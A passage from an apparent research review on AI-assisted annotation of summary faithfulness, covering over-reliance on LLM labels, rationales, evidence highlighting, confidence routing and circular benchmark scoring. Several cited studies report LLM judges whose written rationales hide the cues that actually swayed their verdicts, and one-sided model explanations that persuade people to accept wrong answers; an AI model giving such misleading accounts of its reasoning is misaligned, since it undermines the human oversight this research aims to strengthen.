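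One of the policy experts worked at 330 words a minute with suggestions, faster than most adults read ordinary prose, but agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more than without them. The expert whose agreement rose most saved no time. These individual comparisons are rough because the four experts had different interviews in each condition, but they are a reason not to use speed alone to detect copying.

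For faithfulness, none of these studies measures the saving. UniSumEval and the TREC study publish no comparison of working times.

Projects can save more by leaving some items unchecked. GPT-4 found no errors in about a quarter of translated segments, and translators added none in 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues calculate that skipping these segments would reduce the cost by almost 25% and barely change the ranking of the translation systems. Skipping them may be acceptable for ranking systems but would be risky for finding unfaithful sentences. In UniSumEval's summaries from proprietary models, more than half of the annotators' error judgements were on sentences that Claude 2.1 had passed.

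## Do written rationales inform annotators or persuade them?

In UniSumEval, adding Claude 2.1's rationale to its label raised agreement from 0.55 to 0.63. The rationales may have helped annotators find the relevant evidence, or they may just have made the labels more convincing.

In the earlier example, an evaluator wrongly passes "The library stands beside the park" and gives a plausible reason. If rationales inform people, the reason shows the annotator which part of the article to check, and they reject the label after finding that the library is inside the park. If rationales persuade people, the annotator accepts the label without checking the article, although they might have checked it if they had seen only "no error".

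A study can test whether rationales inform or persuade annotators by showing some people only the label and others the label with its rationale, then comparing their accuracy on items where the label is wrong. Rationales should raise accuracy on those items if they inform people and lower it if they persuade them. When the label is right, rationales should raise accuracy in either case, so overall accuracy can't distinguish the two. Neither UniSumEval nor MSumBench reports a comparison of accuracy with and without rationales on wrongly labeled items, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

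### Critiques that point out flaws in summaries

An early experiment on summaries favours the view that rationales inform annotators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI language model to write critiques, short notes that each point out one flaw. Labellers read summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer passage, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could copy any of them into their own list and edit them.

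Labellers who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. Most of their entries came from the model, and they edited only 15% of those they copied, so they might have been accepting false alarms. To find out, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. The writers later checked what the labellers had found.

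| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws listed per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is unlikely to be chance. Labellers also seem to have been selective, since they saw up to eight critiques but listed fewer than two flaws on average. But the number of invalid flaws rose by about 70%, though their share hardly changed. This increase matters in a faithfulness check because one mistaken objection is enough to mark a sentence as unfaithful.

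The critiques also made labellers judge ordinary summaries more harshly. They found something wrong with 54% of the model's own summaries when they worked alone and 78% when they saw critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody checked how many of the extra complaints were valid.

Most of the critiques were about completeness, meaning missing content, although complaints about accuracy increased too. A more important difference from UniSumEval is that critiques only describe problems, whereas most of Claude 2.1's rationales gave reasons to think a sentence was fine, since more than nine in ten of its labels were "no error". Saunders and colleagues show that a model's objections can help people find flaws they would have missed, but they did not test whether reassuring explanations make people overlook flaws.

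### Right and wrong explanations in fact-checking

Fact-checking experiments do test reassuring explanations, because the model's explanation supports whichever verdict it has reached. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims about subjects covered by Wikipedia were true. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to fool readers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated a short paragraph explaining whether each claim was true, and its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

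Each participant saw one kind of help and judged 20 claims. The table groups the claims by whether GPT-3.5's one-sided explanation gave the right verdict, and it uses the same grouping for participants who never saw that explanation.

| Help shown | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
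| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they apparently did not notice the errors. Many wrote that the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

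The explanations seem to have persuaded people, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. Every one-sided explanation included a verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone. A bare "true" or "false" might have misled people just as often.

The group that saw both passages and an explanation was in a similar position to UniSumEval's annotators. Their ten passages, at 188 words each, came to about 1,900 words, close to the 2,092-word average for UniSumEval's sources. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for people who saw only the explanation, so they probably read the passages. Even so, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation helped people catch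 its mistakes.

Summaries should be easier to check than these claims, for two reasons. The passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, whereas an annotator with the whole source has all the relevant evidence. The claims were also designed to deceive, while most errors in summaries are accidental.

On the other hand, when people saw only a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5 and still answered correctly, they had noticed a contradiction in it in 41% of cases. For example, one true claim said that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but its explanation had him dying in Osterville, Massachusetts, and buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give annotators fewer such clues. People who also had the passages relied much less on contradictions and mostly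 caught wrong explanations by reading the evidence.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments on question answering, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources and inconsistencies in the explanations each reduced reliance on wrong answers.

### Explanations for both verdicts

Si and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 argue both for and against the truth of each claim, and showed people both explanations without saying which verdict the model favoured. Compared with one-sided explanations, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly. Overall accuracy works out at about 69%, slightly below the 74% for one-sided explanations and 73% for passages alone.

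People could no longer simply accept the model's answer, which was usually correct. If they had reacted the same way regardless of the model's accuracy, one-sided explanations would have given higher overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. Most LLM evaluators are right more often than that overall, but not always on unfaithful sentences, so the trade-off is the same as in Rahman and colleagues' debates.

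The participants' comments show how paired explanations can help. In 42% of cases, people chose the side with the stronger argument. In another 27%, they noticed that both explanations led to the same answer, because GPT-3.5 could not make a real case for the other side. MSumBench's annotators could have learned something similar from a Skeptic's weak objection.

GPT-3.5 sometimes invented evidence that made the wrong side convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He was fifth according to the passages, but the explanation supporting the claim repeated that he was third, and some people believed it. The numbered source sentences in MSumBench make such inventions easier to catch if annotators look them up. However, its annotators also saw a tentative label, which may have swayed them somewhat. Si and colleagues removed that influence by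 showing no overall verdict.

One-sided explanations are most dangerous when people cannot check them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people in that position by showing them a model's answer with different kinds of explanation. Both the model's step-by-step reasoning and explanations written after the answer made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Summary annotators can always check the source, so this result probably applies mainly to those who don't.

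### Adding a reason to a label people can already see

Several experiments include the group that Si and colleagues lacked, people who saw the model's answer without an explanation. Their results conflict.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the model's predictions more often but did not raise their average accuracy. People who saw explanations were worse at telling which predictions to follow, and fewer people outperformed the model when the explanations were more persuasive.

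The research lab Megagon reports that in an experiment it published in 2024, wrong labels made annotators less accurate, and adding the model's explanation neither reduced nor increased this effect. When the label was right, annotators who got more help were more accurate.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time.

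| Help shown | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by an LLM | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On LSAT questions, the LLM's explanations helped people use its right answers and reject its wrong ones, as we would expect if explanations inform people rather than persuade them. An LSAT question includes all the text needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation line by line, much as an annotator can check a summary against a short article.

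The comparison has limits, though. People who saw only the model's answer scored well below the model, so many of them evidently found the questions hard, and an explanation may have shown them how to approach the problem. Annotators seldom need that kind of help to check a date against a report. When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanations still got more than half of the questions wrong.

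One plausible reason for the conflict is that explanations inform people when the evidence is short and close at hand, and persuade them when checking is slow or impossible. These experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that this is the cause.

### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied people who had both an explanation and easy access to the evidence. They recruited 208 crowdworkers, each of whom assessed a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. By design, half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw each verdict with the model's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents.

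One group saw no explanation. Another saw an explanation that quoted evidence for the verdict, and the third saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. The table counts a decision as good if the person used a correct verdict or declined to use a wrong one.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
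| Used a correct verdict | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Good decisions overall (calculated) | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. By the test set out at the start, this experiment did not show that the explanations informed or persuaded people. It could easily have missed a modest effect, since everyone saw the same four wrong verdicts and a different four might have given another result.

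People who saw explanations opened fewer documents and made equally good decisions, which suggests that some rationales can stand in for part of the reading. Some participants also used the explanations to catch mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

The participants chose between using the model's prediction and doing more research, so they did not have to decide whether a claim was true. Summary annotators have to choose a label, and when they are in doubt, the machine's label is the easiest choice. Participants used 32% to 39% of the model's wrong verdicts, and annotators may therefore accept wrong labels more often than that.

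Warren and colleagues chose this task after a pilot in which they asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit. After three sessions, they saw that people often read the evidence and ignored the model's verdict and explanation. They then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay more attention to the model. Rationales may therefore have little influence, good or bad, on an annotator who has a short source and enough time. The risk is greater with a long report, because the annotator may read only the passage that the rationale mentions.

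### Does a rationale show how the evaluator reached its label?

Annotators might also take a sensible rationale as a sign that the evaluator judged the sentence properly. In a doctoral thesis on explaining language models, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects how the model arrived at its output, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them reach their goal. An explanation can read well and still give a false picture of how the model works. (Researchers call the first quality "faithfulness" too, but it has nothing to do with whether a summary matches its source.)

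Researchers test this quality by adding an irrelevant cue to the model's instructions. If the cue changes the verdict but the rationale never mentions it, the rationale is incomplete. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to everyday factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when an invented note dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but only 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. None of its rationales mentioned the dates.

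*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and more kinds of cue. Both studies also had the models compare pairs of short stories. The shift in the table is the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the first text when the researchers swapped the cues.

| Model | Cue and type of text | Shift | Rationales that mention the cue |
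|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date, factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity, factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The rationales usually gave reasons such as clarity or completeness, even when the cue had changed the model's choice. In the last row, by contrast, nearly half of Qwen3's rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, though ethnicity hardly affected its verdicts. Whether a rationale mentions a factor is therefore not good evidence of whether that factor influenced the verdict.

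The prompt in these experiments listed the verdict before the reason, so the models probably wrote each reason to fit a choice they had already made. In UniSumEval, Claude 2.1 wrote its reason first. That may help, but Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' step-by-step reasoning also justified biased answers.

In UniSumEval, Claude 2.1 judged some summaries that it had written itself. If it was lenient towards them, its rationales probably would not have revealed this. The rationales could still have been useful if they pointed annotators to the right part of the source, because an annotator can confirm there that the library is inside the park without knowing how the model arrived at "relation error". Annotators need to check the source even when a rationale is well argued.

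In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose between two nearly equivalent summaries of the same document, both written by the same LLM. Without labels, the models chose Summary 1 between 46% and 55% of the time. When labels attributed Summary 1 to an LLM and Summary 2 to older software, they chose Summary 1 between 75% and 100% of the time.

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it is not clear how. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, the models still chose Summary 1 between 75% and 100% of the time. If the models had just favoured whichever summary was labelled as an LLM's work, most of their choices should have reversed.

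The explanations changed too, even where the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues scored the change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are doubtful because, under their formula, any score above 0.5 means that two texts are closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. They also measured how often explanations used language that matched the labels, which was about 43% for Mistral-7B and 10% or less for three of the other models.

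A stricter procedure made the verdicts much more stable. The model first had to write notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then give a verdict. It declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, whatever the labels, and a tie was usually the right answer for such similar summaries. When the prompt only told the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, they still chose Summary 1 between 66% and 92% of the time with the original labels.

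Because the summaries were so alike, Tapwal and colleagues cannot show whether the stricter procedure would catch one wrong word in an otherwise accurate sentence. The procedure's main attraction for human annotators is its quotations, because checking whether a quoted passage appears in the source and supports the summary sentence is a more definite task than deciding whether an argument sounds right.

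## Which kinds of help improve accuracy without over-reliance?

A quoted passage gives annotators evidence to check without giving them a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether such evidence works better alone or with the machine's label, reasons and confidence. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, raters researched online whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. This task, fact verification, is related to judging summary faithfulness but has no fixed source.

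The test set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority vote became the reference label. For the experiments, the researchers recruited crowdworkers through Prolific as raters and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

### How the assistant works

Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

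1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for information for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations as evidence, and software confirms that they match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim.
5. It labels each claim and then the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

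For example, the assistant splits the statement that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C into two claims: that strawberries contain the vitamin, and that the amount is a significant part of what people need each day. It then quotes one source for the 40 mg that adults need each day and another for the 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left an average of 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the machine label, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the label would be "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. This score measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will have a confidence of 100%. On this test set, though, labels with higher confidence were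 more accurate.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The machine's labels were right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the machine.)

People did better than the machine where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the machine was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's labels for those 280 sentences and kept the machine's labels for the other 1,638. The published percentages imply that the machine was right on about 1,513 of the sentences it kept and people on about 200 of theirs, so the combined accuracy was:

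(1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%

The gain over the machine alone is about 30 sentences. This may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

Routing by confidence also leaves many errors unchecked. About 125 of the machine's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences it was confident about, which people never saw. This matters in a faithfulness project because annotators most need to catch unfaithful sentences that the machine confidently labels "no error".

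### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. They ran ten conditions, each with different raters. One condition gave no help, and the other nine showed different parts of the assistant's output. Wherever raters saw evidence, they also saw the search results it came from. In the debate condition, they saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was inaccurate.

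The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates derived from the paper's regression results.

| Help shown | Machine right | Machine wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 72% | about 64% | 68.7% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning | about 78–82% | about 53–57% | about 69–71% |
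| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | about 78–82% | about 53–57% | about 69–71% |
| Label | about 78–82% | about 53–57% | about 69–71% |
| Label and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 86% | about 44% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 58% | 64.9% |

Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the machine was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the machine's reasoning and label made people more accurate when the machine was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong.

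On the sentences the machine had mislabelled, raters were wrong 38.5% of the time without help and about 56% of the time with evidence, reasoning and a label. Over-reliance on this display accounts for the increase of about 17 points.

### Why evidence alone did best

Like highlights, evidence without a label gives people no verdict to copy. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people defer to a label when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. Quoted evidence can also be useful when the assistant's label is wrong, because the assistant may have found the right passage and then misinterpreted it.

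However, raters needed the relevant quotations picked out for them. The search results alone contained much of the same information but did not significantly improve accuracy, and raters spent longer on each sentence with them than in any other condition. All nine kinds of help made raters slower than working alone, and evidence added a good deal of time. A project that wants cheaper labels as well as better ones would have to take that extra time into account.

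Confidence scores did little to prevent over-reliance. All of these 280 sentences had a score of 62% or less, and the instructions told raters they could treat the score as the chance that the assistant was right. Yet adding the score to the full output raised accuracy on the assistant's mistakes only from about 44% to about 46%. The interface also warned people in several places that the information could be misleading.

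Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when a label came with confidence or with evidence and reasoning, but not when it appeared alone. This is weak evidence that a bare label is safer, because the estimated harm from a label with confidence was only slightly larger than the harm from at least one of the displays whose effects narrowly missed significance.

Debate caused no significant over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the machine was right. Raters had about twice as much text to read as in the next-longest condition, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so a better version might help more.

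As with one-sided explanations, the benefit of a label depends on how often the machine is right. If people react to each kind of help in the same way whatever the machine's accuracy, *p*, the table implies:

- accuracy with evidence alone = 0.793*p* + 0.640(1 − *p*)
- accuracy with evidence, reasoning and a label ≈ 0.86*p* + 0.44(1 − *p*)

The label version does better than the evidence version only when *p* is above about 75%. At that point the machine alone is about as accurate as an individual rater with either kind of help, and above it the machine is more accurate. On these figures, there is almost no range of *p* in which showing one person the full output is the best choice for overall accuracy.

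To test majority votes with evidence, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings and combined them with the machine's confident labels. Total accuracy rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% when people worked without help. But this experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain.

### What changed as raters improved

Later experiments suggest that practice improved accuracy considerably. Jain and colleagues again invited the whole pool of raters, many of whom had by then done similar tasks. Without help, individual accuracy on the full test set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above what the earlier raters achieved with evidence.

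Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters, and the fullest display had become harmful. People who saw evidence, reasoning, a label and confidence were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, four points below those without help. The combined results, using majority votes, show the same pattern:

| Help shown to the more experienced raters | Combined accuracy with the machine |
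|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | 88.9% |

About half of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% could therefore have come from better raters instead of the evidence. The researchers did not follow the same individuals over time, so the improvement may also be due to more capable people returning. Either way, a more accurate person loses more accuracy by deferring to a machine that is right only 60% of the time. Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator similarly lost accuracy when correcting a poor tagger.

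Paying for accuracy gave a similar result. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Without help, these raters were right on 67.1% of the sentences the machine mislabelled, compared with 61.4% for raters not offered the bonus. Showing them evidence added only 3.5 points to their overall accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the display with evidence, reasoning and a label.

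Help that works in a pilot with new annotators may stop working during a long project. UniSumEval rewarded long runs of good work, so some of its annotators probably had far more practice than the raters in a one-hour experiment.

### Does routing work with other models and tasks?

Routing works only if people are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured where they are. They asked people whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability that each was true according to GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true.

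If the model's probability is *x*, someone who follows the model will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the accuracy of people who see *x* and then do their own research. The model should decide whenever max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than *V*(*x*). In a first experiment with 1,501 people, it was greater when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values people did better, and at 0.5, where following the model is no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time.

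The model alone had an accuracy of 73.3%. From the first experiment, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of four ways of combining it with people:

| Who decides | People do not see the probability | People see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| The machine decides confident cases | 74.8% | 75.1% |

A second experiment gave results within 1.6 points of these predictions. Showing people the probability helped when they judged every case, but it added almost nothing when the machine decided the cases it was confident about and people judged only the rest. A probability near 0.5 carries little information, but a quotation can be useful even when the machine is unsure.

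Participants mainly erred by relying on the model too little. They would have done better by following it in the cases where it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Jain and colleagues' raters relied on the machine too little in some cases and too much in others. Even with the most persuasive display, they were wrong on 14% of the sentences the machine had labelled correctly.

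There is less reason to route statements to people as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, the best combination of human and model judgments would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

In another study led by Jain, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small benefit across a wider range of tasks, including answering questions about long stories, answering factual questions and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, a majority of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time, and the best routing method was right 69.3% of the time. The study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini from chance.

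People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the items where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not a significant gain, when it was wrong. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Projects that show annotators arguments for both labels, as MSumBench did, should therefore vary which side comes first.

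### Highlights in summary evaluation

For people checking a summary, the natural equivalent of evidence-only help is highlighting passages in the source. Ding and colleagues observed that finding the relevant passages was the slowest part of judging faithfulness, and their interface highlighted likely ones whenever an annotator selected a sentence.

Highlighting was used in summary evaluation before LLM evaluators existed. For *HighRES* (2019), people marked the important parts of articles to help evaluators judge what summaries covered, which is more about completeness than faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), crowdworkers checked summary sentences with and without highlights from an automatic checker, a task closer to fact verification. The researchers considered the highlights useful but warned that they could have biased the workers.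 Agreement was low in both conditions, with kappas of 0.16 and 0.25.

The LongEval experiment is more informative because Krishna and colleagues knew the right answers. They took 100 short pieces of summaries of science-fiction stories and planted an error in half of them, by changing a detail such as a name or by reversing the meaning. Annotators saw either no highlights, highlights from the best of eight automatic methods, or highlights the researchers chose by hand.

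| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss's kappa | Median time per piece | Median time, first five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Even highlighting hand-chosen passages did not improve accuracy. Annotators were already 93% accurate without help, so they had little room to improve, whereas the raters in the Google DeepMind experiment started at 67%. The highlights saved time at first, but this advantage disappeared as annotators got to know the story. They would probably be more useful when annotators judge only one or two sentences from each long source.

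Annotators did not agree with each other more when they saw the same highlights, but in UniSumEval they agreed much more when they saw the same label. This fits the idea that a shared label increases agreement more than shared evidence does, though one small experiment can't establish it.

Highlights can also mislead by leaving out relevant text. Krishna and colleagues marked the best supporting sentences for 125 pieces of human-written summaries and tested how often each method found them. The best method, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three 61% of the time and among its top ten 77% of the time, compared with 30% and 46% for a method based on a relative of BERT, the model behind UniSumEval's highlights. UniSumEval reduces the risk of omission by highlighting much more text.

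Suppose a report announces a contract on one page and its cancellation forty pages later, and a summary sentence says only that the contract is in force. A highlighter may mark the announcement, which closely resembles the summary sentence, and miss the cancellation. An annotator who reads only the highlighted passage will wrongly judge the sentence faithful, because the passage supports it. The warning in Jain and colleagues' interface that quotations could be genuine but insufficient or irrelevant also applies to highlights.

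Five of Krishna and colleagues' annotators said that highlights on model-written summaries were most useful when a summary was mostly correct and copied the source closely. They found highlights less useful for heavily reworded sentences and unsupported claims, where annotators most need help. One wrote that "the hints and the summary often confused similar objects", especially where pronouns were involved. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling annotators to read the whole document and not to rely on highlights alone.

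An LLM could choose better passages than a similarity measure, because it can look for passages that contradict a claim as well as those that resemble it. For the claim that the library stands beside the park, it could quote the phrase that places the library inside the park and leave the verdict to the annotator. None of these experiments tested that kind of help on summaries. It would also be less useful for claims about things the source never mentions.

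## What happens when assisted labels are used to score automatic evaluators?

Researchers often use a project's finished labels as reference labels to test LLM evaluators. If annotators saw one model's verdicts before labeling, some of that model's mistakes will be in the reference labels, and another evaluator can score well by making the same mistakes. Researchers call this problem *circularity*.

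Suppose 100 of 1,000 summary sentences contain an error. The assistant, the model whose labels the annotators see, flags 70 of them, misses the other 30 and raises no false alarms. Annotators correct 6 of the 30 misses and accept 24, an over-reliance rate of 80%, which is slightly above the estimate of 73% from the expert re-check of UniSumEval. The reference labels then mark only 76 of the 100 sentences that contain an error.

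Researchers then use these labels to test three evaluators, none of which flags a truly faithful sentence. The first misses the same errors as the assistant. The second catches 85 of the 100 errors, and its misses are unrelated to the assistant's. The third catches all 100. *Recall* is the share of errors that an evaluator catches.

| Evaluator | True recall | Measured recall | Correct flags counted as false alarms | True balanced accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
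|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same blind spots as the assistant | 70% | 92% | 0 | 85% | 96% |
| Unrelated misses | 85% | 86% | 20 | 92.5% | 92% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 24 | 100% | 99% |

The first evaluator appears to have a recall of 92%, because it catches 70 of the 76 errors on the list. It scores higher than the second evaluator, which is actually much better. The perfect evaluator still has the highest balanced accuracy, because its 24 false alarms are a small share of the 924 sentences labelled faithful. But its ordinary accuracy is 97.6%, lower than the 99.4% of the evaluator that shares the assistant's blind spots.

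### How far assisted labels can raise a model's score

The most direct measurement comes from a related task, the topic-labelling experiment in which Schroeder and colleagues found that shared suggestions raise agreement. They pre-registered it, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses in advance, and recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible labels. A label counted if at least three of a quote's five annotators chose it. Each person worked in one of four conditions:

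- no suggestions;
- GPT-4's labels listed below the quote;
- the same list, with a note that it came from AI;
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options.

The researchers also tried the plain list with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotes from discussions in Boston.

Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface showed them. This changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Unassisted annotators applied "basing decisions on data", one of the reasons people gave for their choices about vaccines, to 4 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

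Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds), though the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators felt more confident about their work but did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task. Those questions were easy, and nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on them, so they would not have detected a modest change in understanding.

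Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the unassisted labels and again against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. They used F1, which combines the share of the reference labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are right, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same both times, so the whole rise came from the change in the reference labels.

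The size of the rise varied. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score went from 0.20 to 0.76. For discussion of life after the pandemic, its score was already 0.81 and did not change.

Some of the rise may be justified if the suggestions drew attention to labels that people would otherwise have overlooked. The experiment had no independent set of correct answers to test this against.

Assisted labels could also favour models other than the one that assisted. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against unassisted people. Labels influenced by GPT-4 would therefore probably favour Llama too, although the experiment did not test this. Excluding the assisting model from a comparison may not make the comparison fair.

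### Is faithfulness subjective enough for this to matter?

Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task. Judging faithfulness is usually less open to interpretation, because the summary can be checked against a source text. If a report gives 1910 as the year a library opened and the summary gives 1920, the summary is wrong regardless of the machine label. We should therefore expect a smaller effect for faithfulness than the 0.32 rise in GPT-4's score.

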